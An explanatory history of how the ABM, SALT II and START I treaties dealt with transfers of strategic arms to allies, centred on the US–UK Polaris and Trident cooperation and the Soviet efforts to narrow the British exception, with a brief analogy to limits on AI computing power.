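# Transfer bans and the exception for allies in the START treaties

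## How a two-country arms limit can be evaded through an ally

In the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their long-range nuclear forces. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I in Moscow on 31 July 1991. New START followed in 2010 and expired in 2026. Two states negotiated each treaty, but START I had five parties by the time it took effect, because the Soviet Union had broken up and a protocol signed in Lisbon in May 1992 put Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine in its place. Each treaty banned transfers of the limited weapons to states outside it, with an exception for arms cooperation already under way. The exception existed because of Britain, which buys its submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) from the United States.

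These clauses exist because either party to a two-country limit can try to keep more of the limited item in a friendly country that has not signed the agreement. A limit on AI computing power would have the same gap if a state could put its chips in an ally's data centres.

### What START I limited

START I covered "strategic offensive arms", which in practice meant intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) launched from land, SLBMs, the launchers for both, and heavy bombers. Article II, in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, gave each side seven years from entry into force to come down to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers. Those could have at most 6,000 warheads attributed to them, 4,900 of which could be on ballistic missiles. Both sides started well above that:

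| | Limit for each side | United States, September 1990 | Soviet Union, September 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 1,600 | 2,246 | 2,500 |
| Attributed warheads | 6,000 | 10,563 | 10,271 |
| Attributed warheads on ballistic missiles | 4,900 | 8,210 | 9,416 |

START counted "attributed" warheads. The U.S. government's commentary on the treaty, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, defines a START warhead as a unit of account and not a physical object. The treaty's database listed a fixed number of warheads for each existing type of missile, whatever it actually carried. According to the White House fact sheet at the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1991), each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, though it might be equipped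 to carry twenty missiles. The treaty did not limit nuclear warheads in storage.

These ceilings covered only the deployed arms of the treaty's parties. The treaty counted submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) by launch tube, treating each tube as holding one missile from the day the submarine first entered the water. Each side had to keep spare SLBMs at declared kinds of site, but START I did not limit how many it could own overall. So an American-made SLBM in the tube of a British submarine added nothing to the American total.

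### Why the ally stays free

A treaty binds only the states that join it. Suppose A and B each accept a ceiling of 1,600 missiles, and A is already at the ceiling. A then builds another 100 missiles and sells them to C, an ally that is not a party to the treaty. A still has 1,600 missiles under the treaty, but B now has to plan against 1,700 if C would fight on A's side.

Most of the disagreement is about that last condition. If C's forces are an extension of A's, the sale lets A evade the limit. But if C decides independently when to use its weapons, B is asking to limit a state that never agreed to any limit, and A has no authority to accept one on C's behalf.

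The Soviet Union raised this problem as early as 1972, when the two countries first capped strategic launchers. That agreement allowed the United States up to 710 SLBM launchers on 44 submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950 launchers. According to a summary from the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the Soviet Union then declared that if America's NATO allies enlarged their fleets of modern submarines, it would have the right to enlarge its own to match. The United States replied that it did not accept the claim.

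The Soviet declaration was a unilateral statement, which records one side's position and which the other side can reject. Treaty articles and agreed statements bind both parties. An agreed statement is an interpretation or exception that the two sides have adopted together. START I has thirty-eight of these in an annex, and the American commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements* treats them as legally binding and as part of the treaty. Changing the substance of an article or an agreed statement normally requires an amendment and a new ratification.

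Ministers addressed some START I matters in letters to each other rather than in the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Certain Correspondence Related to the Treaty* classifies these letters as not legally binding, although a few contain political commitments.

### Three routes and the clauses meant to close them

A state can evade the limit most directly by giving or selling finished weapons to its ally. Arms reductions can make this more tempting, because a state that has to retire weapons may prefer selling them to an ally over scrapping them. Under START I, the United States had to give up about 650 deployed missiles and bombers and the Soviet Union 900. A non-transfer clause is meant to prevent such transfers. In START I's version, the First Agreed Statement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements*, the parties agree not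 to transfer arms "subject to the limitations of the Treaty" to third States, meaning states outside the treaty, except under patterns of cooperation that already existed.

A state can also keep ownership of its weapons but station them on an ally's territory. This need not change the count, since the weapons still belong to a party to the treaty, but it weakens verification. START I inspectors could visit declared sites in the United States and the former Soviet Union but had no right to inspect a base in a third country. Stationing can also bring weapons closer to their targets. START I addresses this with a basing ban in paragraph 28 of Article V. Such basing was a current issue in 1991 because American missile submarines had been operating from Holy Loch in Scotland for almost thirty years.

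The remaining way to evade the limit is to help the ally build its own weapons by providing designs, components, engineers, training or time on a test range. The ally makes the missile or warhead itself, so no weapon covered by the limit crosses a border.

Drafters have tried to prevent this with two kinds of clause. A non-circumvention clause, like the one in the SALT II treaty of 1979, is a broad promise not to defeat the treaty's purpose through other states or by other means. A conflicting-obligations clause, like Article XVI of START I, is a narrower promise not to take on international commitments that contradict the treaty. According to the American commentary, Article XVI covers informal arrangements between governments as well as written agreements. But a promise of technical help contradicts START I only if another provision forbids such help, and the transfer ban does not. The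 ban covers arms limited by the treaty, which START I defines as particular pieces of hardware. For missiles that a country stores in stages, for example, the first stage counts as the whole missile. Under that wording, selling an ally a first stage would be a transfer, but selling it a guidance system or blueprints would not. Help with the design of nuclear warheads is even further outside the ban, since the treaty does not limit warheads as physical objects.

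Technical help to an ally tends to remain open as a way around a two-country limit. The White House fact sheet's short paragraph on non-circumvention and third countries covers the transfer ban, its exception and the basing ban, but not technical help. Such help is also hard to police in practice. Satellites can photograph a submarine base and inspectors can count launch tubes, but neither can do much about engineers sharing drawings.

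### What the United States supplies and what Britain provides

By the 1960s the United States was doing all three of these things with Britain. The two main agreements predate any American-Soviet limit on strategic arms, so this was not evasion, but because of them Washington could not accept a plain transfer ban.

The United States and Britain signed the older agreement, the Mutual Defence Agreement, on 3 July 1958. The United Nations' *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* (1959) contains the full text. The agreement mainly covers the sharing of classified information, on subjects such as military reactors and delivery systems for nuclear weapons. Each side also shares weapons information where it judges this necessary to improve the other's ability to design and build warheads. The United States also agreed to let Britain buy one complete nuclear propulsion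 plant for a submarine, with uranium fuel for ten years.

Article V of the 1958 agreement bans any transfer of "atomic weapons", but the definition of that term excludes the means of transporting or propelling the device where this is a separable part. The ban therefore does not cover a missile without a warhead.

The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement is still in force. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), it has been amended ten times and is the most comprehensive arrangement of its kind that the United States has with any country. The 2024 amendment removed a ten-year expiry date on physical transfers, so the whole agreement now runs indefinitely. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* states that the agreement covers nuclear material, submarine propulsion technology and non-nuclear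 components, among other things. The ministry also states that the agreement does not provide for the transfer of nuclear weapons or of control over them.

A separate contract covers the missiles. President Kennedy and Prime Minister Macmillan settled the principle at Nassau in December 1962, and the two governments signed the *Polaris Sales Agreement* (UK Foreign Office, 1963) on 6 April 1963. Under the agreement, the United States sells Britain Polaris missiles, the American SLBMs of the time, with their guidance units but "less warheads". It also sells the equipment to launch and aim the missiles and navigate the submarine. The agreement covers spare parts, training, engineering services, the use of American missile ranges, and blueprints detailed enough for Britain to manufacture what it needs to maintain, repair and modify the equipment. Britain provides the submarines and the warheads.

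Polaris was a direct sale that included a good deal of technical help. It was also open-ended, because Article IV obliges each government to make its later improvements to the system available to the other. The Polaris agreement excludes information about the reactors of American submarines, which falls under the 1958 agreement.

Britain needed to replace Polaris by the early 1990s. In July 1980, in letters published as *Sale of Trident I Missiles to the United Kingdom*, Carter and Thatcher (1980) agreed that Britain would buy Trident I missiles for a force of four or five submarines. Thatcher asked for the missiles complete with their multiple re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads to different targets, "less only the warheads themselves". The following year the United States decided to speed up its purchase of the newer Trident II (D5) and retire Trident I sooner than planned. To avoid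 leaving Britain with a missile its supplier was phasing out, Reagan and Thatcher (1982) switched the sale to Trident II in March 1982, on similar terms.

The UK Foreign Office's *Exchange of Notes* (1983), dated 19 October 1982, extended the 1963 agreement to Trident II in about a page of text. The two governments agreed to read every reference to Polaris as a reference to Trident II as well. The only other change was to Britain's contribution to American research and development, which had been a 5 per cent surcharge on Polaris missiles and equipment and became a fixed $116 million, in 1982 dollars, for Trident II. In 1991, "existing" cooperation could therefore mean either the missile then on order or the practice of replacing it.

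Throughout, Britain has bought American missiles and relied on American support to keep them working. It has provided its own submarines and warheads, with the benefit of design information the two countries have exchanged since 1958. START I's accounting fits this division awkwardly because the treaty counts each re-entry vehicle on a missile as one warhead. Under the letters of 1980 and 1982, the United States supplies the re-entry vehicles and Britain supplies the nuclear explosives.

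Whether Moscow had good reason to add these missiles to the American total depends on who would decide to fire them, and the letters contain evidence for both sides. Thatcher promised to assign the Trident force to NATO and to use it for the defence of the Western alliance "in all circumstances", which a Soviet planner could reasonably read as describing one combined force. But the promise had an exception for cases where the British government decided that supreme national interests were at stake, and Britain could invoke it without asking Washington. Thatcher also wrote in both letters that the sale would be consistent with the two countries' "present and prospective" international obligations. The British government evidently expected that a future arms treaty might obstruct the sale.

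Bush and Gorbachev signed START I, a two-country arms limit, more than three years before Britain first sent Trident II missiles on patrol. According to the U.S. Navy's *Polaris Sales Agreement*, HMS Vanguard began that patrol in December 1994. A transfer ban with no exception for allies would have forced the United States to choose between the treaty and selling the missiles to Britain.

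## 1972–1979: from the ABM Treaty's transfer ban to SALT II's non-circumvention clause

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to ban transfers in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which they signed on 26 May 1972. The treaty limited defensive systems for shooting down long-range missiles in flight. Article IX forbids each party to transfer these systems and their components to other states or to deploy them "outside its national territory" (text at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library).

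The agreement on strategic launchers that the two countries signed the same day had no such article. The Soviet Union tried to put one into its successor, the SALT II treaty, and the United States refused. In 1979 they settled on a general promise not to circumvent the treaty. The promise did not mention transfers.

### Why a flat ban worked for missile defences

Article IX closed two of the ways around a two-country limit by banning both the transfer of weapons to an ally and their basing on an ally's territory. The negotiators dealt with technical help in an agreed statement, which the heads of the two delegations initialled on the day of signing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) records the parties' understanding that Article IX forbids giving other states technical descriptions or blueprints "specially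 worked out" for building the limited systems. That wording leaves some room for other technical help. An ally could learn from general radar engineering or the design of an ordinary anti-aircraft missile, neither of which is specially worked out for missile defence.

The two governments gave up very little by accepting this ban. The treaty allowed each of them two defended areas, one around the capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with at most 100 interceptor missiles in each. The Soviet Union had a system around Moscow. The United States was building one in North Dakota and had to abandon another in Montana. No ally had a contract to buy either system. In its June 1972 explanation to President Nixon, the State Department (1972) wrote that the treaty did not conflict with any American obligation under other international agreements. Britain stood to gain from the treaty's limits,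 because a small force of British missiles had a better chance of getting past 100 interceptors than past an unlimited number.

The treaty could have disturbed one existing arrangement with allies. The United States had radars abroad to give early warning of a missile attack, including one at Fylingdales in England, and such radars can also help to guide a defence. Article VI required each party to put any early-warning radars it deployed "in the future" on the edge of its own territory, facing outward. The State Department explained that this ruled out new radars in third countries but did not affect existing ones. So the ABM Treaty already contained an exception for existing cooperation, which the drafters made without naming an ally by applying the rule only to future radars.

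Washington could not have given Nixon the same assurance about a transfer ban on offensive missiles. The Polaris Sales Agreement of 1963 required the United States to sell Britain missiles, spare parts and blueprints. A ban copied from Article IX and its agreed statement would have prohibited all of these sales. The American delegation therefore stated for the record on 18 April 1972, five weeks before the signing, that Article IX set no precedent for a treaty on offensive arms. It called the transfer of offensive arms "a far more complex issue, which may require a different solution".

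The delegation did not explain what made the issue complex. The Federation of American Scientists lists the delegation's statement as unilateral, so it did not bind the Soviet Union. In the same negotiations, the Soviet Union claimed a right to match any new submarines in the NATO allies' fleets, but the United States did not accept this claim. Each government began the next round of talks with a position on allies that the other had not accepted.

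### The Soviet drafts of 1975

Those talks, known as SALT II, opened in November 1972. A joint draft dated 13 November 1975, part of the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, shows where they stood three years later. The draft puts disputed wording in brackets and numbers each bracket to show which side proposed the wording. The non-circumvention and non-transfer articles are both entirely in Soviet brackets.

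The non-transfer article would have committed each party not to transfer strategic offensive arms to other states and "not to assist in their development". It listed components, technical descriptions and blueprints as examples of such help. Because it covered any help with development, it was broader than the 1972 ban, which covered only documents specially worked out for the purpose. It had no exception for cooperation already under way. If the United States had accepted the article, complying with the treaty would have required it to break the Polaris agreement, leaving Britain without a supplier of missiles for its submarines.

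The Soviet non-circumvention article was vaguer but also very broad. It would have barred any action that "could lead to" the agreement being weakened or circumvented, through third states or in any other manner. A party could have violated it without intending to evade the agreement, since almost any improvement in an ally's forces could be said to weaken a limit on the United States.

Moscow also tried to use this article to limit American weapons in Europe. In August 1975 the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, proposed that the United States make a related statement promising not to build up, and to reduce, nuclear systems that could reach the Soviet Union because of where they were deployed. These "forward-based systems" were mainly American aircraft in Europe and on carriers, which the talks had left outside the ceilings. A week later Semenov said his side would raise both forward-based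 systems and nuclear weapons in third countries in the next round. The American negotiator, U. Alexis Johnson, replied on 11 September that the United States did not agree to include either subject in the terms of reference.

The Americans therefore objected for reasons beyond British missiles. Moscow could use a general clause, if accompanied by a Soviet statement about weapons in Europe, to reopen a dispute that the numerical limits had avoided.

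An American paper attached to the draft proposed signing what the two sides had already agreed, deleting both Soviet articles, and putting "non-transfer and non-circumvention" on a list of postponed issues. The aim was to settle those issues before the 1972 launcher agreement expired in October 1977. The paper also proposed no limits for the time being on the Soviet Backfire bomber or on cruise missiles of less than intercontinental range.

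Nobody disputed a related article in the draft, under which each party would undertake not to assume international obligations that conflicted with the agreement. The United States could easily accept this as long as no other article banned transfers. Combined with the Soviet non-transfer article, however, it would also have prevented Washington from signing a new sales agreement with Britain when Polaris wore out.

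### Cruise missiles and the European allies

By the time the talks resumed under President Carter in 1977, the transfer question extended beyond Britain because several European governments had become interested in the cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft that carries a warhead.

*The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (Huisken, 1980) reports that the American version was about 20 feet long, narrow enough to fit in a submarine's torpedo tube, and had flown more than 2,000 miles in tests. It flew below 200 feet and corrected its course by comparing the ground beneath it with a stored map of elevations, which was expected to bring it within 100 to 300 feet of its target. The Soviet Union was replacing its older missiles aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads, and had about 140 SS-20 launchers in operation by the end of 1979. Many NATO officials thought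 a long-range, ground-launched cruise missile would be a good response. As their enthusiasm grew, Huisken writes, American negotiators had less and less freedom to accept limits on the weapon.

Cruise missiles were especially hard to cover with a transfer ban. An observer cannot tell a cruise missile's range or warhead type by looking at it, and the American versions for aircraft, submarines and ground launchers shared an engine and a guidance system. A treaty could allow short-range cruise missiles and limit long-range ones, but a ban on technical help could hardly make the same distinction, because an engine or guidance unit that the United States sold an ally for a short-range missile would also work in a long-range one.

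These worries became public in early December 1977, at a meeting of NATO ministers. According to *European Reactions to SALT II*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, the main concern was that the agreements might bar the transfer of American cruise missile technology to the allies. The British, West German and French leaders still publicly supported Carter's efforts, and Chancellor Helmut Schmidt promised to press for early ratification. According to the paper, this baffled American critics of SALT II, who knew that the same leaders had doubts about parts of the treaty.

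The negotiators dealt with cruise missiles themselves in a Protocol, a short-term agreement attached to the treaty that was due to expire at the end of 1981. Article II of the Protocol, in the Federation of American Scientists text, bars each party from deploying cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres on land-based or sea-based launchers. Missiles within that limit could not reach Soviet territory from Western Europe. *Some misgivings in Europe*, a May 1979 newspaper report on Papers Past, describes the limit as a specific source of anxiety among the allies. Officials in Washington tried to reassure them by pointing out that the missiles would not be ready before the Protocol expired.

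That answer addressed the dates but not what might follow. In a joint statement of principles, the two sides also agreed to take up the Protocol's issues in their next negotiations (Federation of American Scientists, 1979). An ally counting on cruise missiles in the mid-1980s could reasonably fear that a three-year limit would become the starting point for a permanent one.

The allies had no seat at the talks, but their concerns gave them some influence. *Beyond Parity*, a history of Europe and the SALT talks in the Carter years, argues that the NATO allies began to help shape American arms control policy in this period. It treats the later negotiations on intermediate-range missiles as a result of that influence. The European allies and the United States both wanted to keep the Soviet article on transfers out of the treaty.

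### What Articles XII and XIII contain

Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The treaty omitted the Soviet non-transfer article but kept a shorter version of the non-circumvention article. In Article XII, as published by the U.S. Department of State, each party promises not to circumvent the treaty's provisions "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". In Article XIII, the conflicting-obligations clause, each party promises "not to assume any international obligations which would conflict with this Treaty".

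Every change from the Soviet draft narrowed the promise. The parties no longer undertook to avoid actions that "could lead to" a bad result, or to refrain from weakening the treaty. They undertook only not to circumvent its provisions. The United States accepted a general principle and in return avoided a rule about particular items.

| | Handing over weapons | Basing weapons abroad | Technical help |
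|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, Article IX and agreed statement (1972) | Banned | Banned | Banned if specially worked out for limited systems |
| Soviet draft articles for SALT II (1975) | Banned | Separate demand that the United States reduce systems within reach of the Soviet Union | Banned, including components and blueprints |
| SALT II, Article XII (1979) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

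The negotiators printed their agreed interpretations beneath the articles they explain, and many are extremely precise. Article VII forbids a "significant increase" in the number of launchers for testing and training, and an agreed statement defines that as fifteen per cent or more. Another passage covers eighteen launchers at a single Soviet test range, of which twelve had to be eliminated and six could be converted. The negotiators added no interpretations to Articles XII and XIII. They did not define circumvention, list any banned transfers or write down an exception for Britain.

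The negotiators probably omitted a definition deliberately, because any definition would have forced them to settle the transfer question, which had been in dispute for at least four years.

### Two readings of the clause

In June 1979, the United States told the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, how it interpreted Article XII. It said the article only made explicit a duty that any party to a treaty already has, and added nothing to the obligations in the other articles. Existing cooperation with allies would therefore continue, and the treaty would not prevent the United States from helping them to modernise. Washington would still decide requests for weapons and technology case by case. This assurance was one party's interpretation and did not bind the Soviet Union. Twelve years later, START I protected existing cooperation through a written exception that both sides had accepted.

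The Soviet drafts of 1975 point to a much broader interpretation, in which supplying an ally with strategic arms, or helping it develop them, in itself undermined the limits. If Article XII kept that meaning, it would cover American support for any allied force that added to the threat the Soviet Union had to plan against.

The drafting history favours the United States. Moscow proposed an explicit ban on transfers and technical help, but the final treaty does not contain one. Both governments had agreed to such a ban in 1972, so they knew how to write one. It would be odd if the treaty's general article had all the effects of the specific one the Soviet Union gave up.

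But the American interpretation also has a problem. If Article XII added nothing to the other articles, it is hard to see why the Soviet Union wanted it or why it refers to other states. It opens by stating that its purpose is to ensure the treaty's "viability and effectiveness", and Article IX of the ABM Treaty opens with nearly the same phrase before banning transfers. A Soviet lawyer could have argued that the parties meant the two clauses to serve a similar function.

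The most important case for the non-circumvention clause in 1979 was the replacement of Britain's Polaris missiles. An American sale of missiles to Britain would not breach SALT II's numerical limits, because these applied to each party's launchers, not its stock of missiles. The treaty defined an SLBM launcher as one installed on a submarine, and the launcher began to count once the submarine had started sea trials. A missile sold to Britain would never be in an American launcher, and American-made launching equipment would become a launcher only when the British had built it into a British submarine.

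Article XIII does not change this. It applies to obligations that a party assumes, which suggests new ones, so it did not affect the agreements of 1958 and 1963. A contract to replace Polaris would be new, but it would still be allowed unless another provision of the treaty prohibited the sale, which depends on Article XII.

According to data the Federation of American Scientists published with the treaty, the United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers, 656 SLBM launchers and 574 heavy bombers in November 1978, or 2,284 in all. The Soviet Union had 2,504. Britain's four Polaris submarines carried 64 missiles, less than 3 per cent of the American total. If Britain replaced them with another 64, the United States would hardly be using its ally to escape a ceiling.

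A Soviet negotiator had two fairly good replies. First, SALT II set a ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981, so the Soviet Union would have to dismantle about 250 while the British force stayed outside the count. Second, a replacement could be a much better weapon. The treaty had separate limits for missiles with multiple warheads that can be aimed at different targets, and an agreed statement listed the American missiles in that class, including Trident I, which Britain chose the following year, but not Polaris. With Trident, Britain would have 64 or more launchers of a kind the treaty specifically restricted, and none would count towards anybody's limit.

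Even so, the American interpretation is the better one for a replacement on roughly the same scale. The British purchases began before there was any ceiling, and the treaty did not limit what Britain could own.

That interpretation goes too far in other cases. Suppose the United States had reached its ceiling and then sold 200 new launchers to a NATO ally that had never had any, with American officers helping to plan their use. No article limits the ally's launchers, so the sale would be legal if Article XII added nothing. Yet most people would call this circumventing the treaty through another state, so the clause must rule out something of this kind. It gives no test, such as the number of weapons or who controls them, for distinguishing replacement from evasion.

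For cruise missiles, whether a transfer would have counted as circumvention depends on its date and on what the United States transferred. Until the end of 1981, the Protocol would have prohibited Washington from deploying long-range cruise missiles on land or at sea. If it had given West Germany finished missiles to deploy there in 1980, it would have done through an ally what it had promised not to do itself, and the Soviet Union would have had a strong case. But the Protocol did not prohibit developing these missiles or flight-testing them with a single warhead, so sharing designs would not have circumvented any prohibition. After the Protocol expired, no limit on ground-launched cruise missiles would have remained to circumvent.

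Air-launched cruise missiles were a harder case, and the Protocol did not cover them. The treaty itself, which was to last until the end of 1985, counted every bomber of a type equipped with long-range cruise missiles as a heavy bomber, but it would not have counted an ally's bombers. If the United States had armed allied bombers with such missiles while its own force was at the ceiling, it would have had trouble defending this as ordinary cooperation.

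So the clause probably permitted what Britain wanted and much of what the other Europeans wanted. But the Soviet Union could still protest any of these transfers with a plausible argument, and a U.S. president trying to preserve the treaty might refuse the allies a legal transfer to avoid a dispute.

### The Senate debate and the unratified treaty

Carter sent SALT II to the Senate on 22 June 1979, and the hearings began in July. Both liberals and conservatives attacked it. Officials answered that the Soviet Union had refused deeper reductions and that limiting nuclear arms was a step-by-step process, according to Papers Past's *Soviets rejected bigger cuts, say treaty advocates*.

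An unclear clause could be fixed by getting the Soviet Union to accept clearer wording, but the administration did not want such amendments. The testimony of Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, in part 3 of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearings, *The SALT II Treaty* (1979), shows why. Toon argued that the treaty in no way weakened the security of America's friends and allies. He warned that amendments requiring renegotiation would, at best, reopen questions of concern to the Soviet Union that the treaty had settled in America's favour. At worst, he said, Moscow would refuse to discuss changes.

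Toon was speaking about amendments in general, but his argument applies well to Article XII. The United States had kept a transfer ban out of the treaty. If the Senate had demanded a written exception for Polaris and its successor, Soviet negotiators could have replied that an exception makes sense only if there is a ban, and proposed their non-transfer article again. Britain would then have faced a clear ban with an exception still to be negotiated, instead of an unclear clause that probably allowed the sale.

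Leaving the clause alone also carried a risk. Because the treaty did not mention sales to allies, each future sale would depend on an American interpretation that the Soviet Union had never endorsed. A later administration could abandon that interpretation, and the allies would have no treaty text to hold it to. This was a weakness for a country ordering submarines that would serve for decades.

The Senate never voted on the treaty. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate's majority leader on 3 January 1980 to delay the debate. The treaty did not enter into force, as NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)* records. According to the history in *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, signing it still obliged each party to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until that party made clear that it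 did not intend to join.

Beyond that duty, the limits rested on parallel political promises. Carter declared in 1980 that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. In May 1982 President Reagan promised to do nothing to undercut the SALT agreements if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Reagan later accused Moscow of violating its commitment but decided in June 1985 to continue the policy.

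Under these arrangements, nobody had to decide what Article XII meant. The two governments could discuss compliance disputes in the Standing Consultative Commission, but it could not impose an interpretation on either of them. The cruise missiles deployed in Western Europe from 1983 did not test the clause either, because they arrived after the Protocol's expiry date and the United States kept control of them rather than transferring them to its allies.

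The sale of Trident missiles to Britain came closer to testing SALT II's non-circumvention clause. Carter and Thatcher agreed on the sale in July 1980, six months after the Senate debate on the treaty stopped. At that point, no treaty in force between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted the transfer of offensive missiles. Only the SALT II clause addressed the subject, and neither country had ratified that treaty.

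## 1982–1991: the Soviet attempt to narrow the British exception

The START talks opened in Geneva on 29 June 1982, about two years after Carter and Thatcher agreed on the Trident sale. In the SALT II talks, the Soviet Union had proposed a transfer ban with no exception for Britain. By 1990 it had accepted an exception, but its negotiators tried to limit it to Trident II, and then to SLBMs in general. START I contains neither limit.

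### Inspectors and British submarines

Disagreement over missile defence, rather than over Britain, held up the treaty for most of the decade. President Reagan wanted to develop a defence with weapons in space. The Soviet Union would not reduce its offensive arms unless the United States promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for at least ten years.

In *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, Nazarkin (2021), who headed the Soviet delegation from April 1989, recalls how Moscow gave up this condition. In February 1986, he suggested to Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze that the Soviet Union stop asking for a binding promise and simply state that it would leave START if the United States violated the ABM Treaty. Shevardnadze took notes but did not react. In September 1989, he adopted the idea at a meeting with Secretary of State James Baker in Wyoming, and this removed the main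 obstacle to the treaty. A year later, Nazarkin offered the Americans the same kind of statement about Britain.

The United States had less room to bargain over British missiles. It had repeatedly assured London since the late 1970s that it would accept no limits on existing cooperation, according to a paper attached to the *Memorandum From Arnold Kanter of the National Security Council Staff* of September 1990. It also maintained that START was a bilateral agreement and created no duties for a third country.

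According to the State Department's *START Negotiations and Trident* (1988), a secret one-page fact sheet, Washington had recently decided to let each side demand short-notice inspections at listed sites where it suspected illegal missile activity. Each side could also request inspections elsewhere, but the other could refuse. Because START was strictly bilateral, all Soviet inspections would take place on American territory.

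That rule alone did not protect Britain, because its submarines would be using an American base. The department therefore added that Soviet inspectors would not board British submarines, even if they carried Trident or used American facilities.

In December 1988, a British member of Parliament asked how the treaty would verify the Trident missiles in the Royal Navy's custody, given that the British and American navies would share a pooled stock. The same missile could sit in an American launch tube and later in a British one. The Foreign Office minister William Waldegrave replied that the talks covered only American and Soviet weapons (Hansard, 1988). Britain had no seat at the talks, but Waldegrave added that it kept in regular contact with both governments about START.

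### The American statement of December 1989

On 9 December 1989 the United States formally described its nuclear cooperation with Britain to the Soviet Union. According to the American commentary on the treaty, published by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States said that Britain had a legal and sovereign right to an independent nuclear deterrent, and that Washington was committed to a "broad pattern of close cooperation" in maintaining and modernising it. On strategic weapons, this cooperation included the sale of Trident II under a longstanding agreement.

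The statement also covered support after the sale. Britain would use American test ranges and other facilities, and the United States would store Britain's undeployed Trident II missiles at Kings Bay, Georgia, and prepare them for issue. Soviet negotiators therefore could not later complain that Washington had hidden the extent of the arrangement.

But the statement did not define the arrangement's limits. It described the Trident sale as one part of a broad pattern meant to keep the British deterrent modern. Under that description, the United States could later sell Britain a different kind of weapon and still be continuing the pattern. In 1990 Moscow objected to this lack of a limit, not to anything Britain had ordered.

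### Shevardnadze's objection in May 1990

For a few weeks in the spring of 1990, the issue looked easy to settle. Before a ministerial meeting in Washington in early April, Nazarkin telephoned the American chief negotiator, Richard Burt, and went through the Soviet position. Burt reported to Baker in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation* that, according to Nazarkin, Moscow would be ready to reach agreement on non-circumvention, the heading under which both delegations discussed transfers to Britain.

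The ministers met again in Moscow from 15 to 19 May. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Moscow to the Department of State* (1990), Burt told Nazarkin on 17 May that it was the Americans' turn to make the next move on non-circumvention. By the end of the meeting, Shevardnadze had received an American draft statement about Trident II and Britain, which had made matters worse.

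Baker and Shevardnadze discussed the British exception on the last day, with only interpreters and a notetaker each present. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Shevardnadze said that the Soviet Union had no argument about Trident II. He objected that the American wording would allow the transfer to Britain of "all kinds of strategic arms" that the treaty covered.

Baker replied that the exception applied only to existing patterns of cooperation, and that the United States explained in its statement that these patterns would not be transformed. Shevardnadze asked whether the statement could be made more definitive. Baker ended the discussion by saying that non-circumvention "still remains to be done".

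Baker's answer was circular because the exception covered the existing pattern, and the only description of that pattern was the American statement Shevardnadze was objecting to. Baker did not say whether selling Britain a bomber would count as transforming the pattern. If it would, Washington could have put that in writing without giving anything up, and if it would not, Shevardnadze had understood the statement correctly.

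Pressure from the Soviet armed forces may explain why Nazarkin's optimism in April did not last. He had warned Burt that the military was anxious about parts of the treaty and might try to undo agreements already made. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow meeting recounts that Baker met new Soviet conditions on an American cruise missile just after President Gorbachev had agreed to exempt it, and that he took this as a reminder of the military's role. A simpler explanation is that the Soviet side expected a statement about Trident in April and received one in May that went further. The two explanations could both be true, but only the second has direct support, from what Shevardnadze told Baker.

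Gorbachev also pressed Baker on the issue, according to Kanter. At the Washington summit in early June, the Americans maintained that START could not constrain their cooperation with Britain. They said there was no real problem, because the cooperation would not make Britain a nuclear superpower. The British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, then wrote to Shevardnadze, stressing how much the cooperation mattered to Britain and assuring him that future British strategic forces would be relatively small.

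### Whose missile is it during a test?

The two sides settled one part of the British question that summer. START I bans a party from flight-testing a missile with more re-entry vehicles than the number of warheads attributed to its type. Britain would be flying the same missile as the United States, Trident II, but was not bound by the ban. American negotiators had told their Soviet counterparts that Britain could test and deploy Trident II with any warhead configuration, and that this would not change the number attributed to the American missile.

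A suspicious reader might think the United States could use British tests to get around the rule. Britain could fly a Trident II with a heavier load than START allowed, using American ranges and tracking equipment, and American engineers would learn how the missile performed.

On 11 July 1990 the American chief negotiator gave an assurance that addressed part of the Soviet concern, according to the commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists. The United States would treat any ICBM or SLBM launched from a test range, or from anywhere else on American soil, as an American missile subject to all the treaty's rules, including the limits on re-entry vehicles. Launches of British missiles from British submarines remained a matter for Britain alone, and the treaty did not cover American help with them, such as radar and radio tracking. The Soviet chief negotiator replied that the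 Soviet Union was satisfied.

The assurance ruled out the crudest abuse, in which the United States would fire a missile from its own territory and call it British. It still allowed tests from British submarines, the kind a submarine force was most likely to need. The Soviet Union could tolerate these tests because the United States could make only limited use of what it learned from them. To benefit, it would have had to put the heavier load on its own deployed missiles, but the treaty forbade that and inspectors could check for it.

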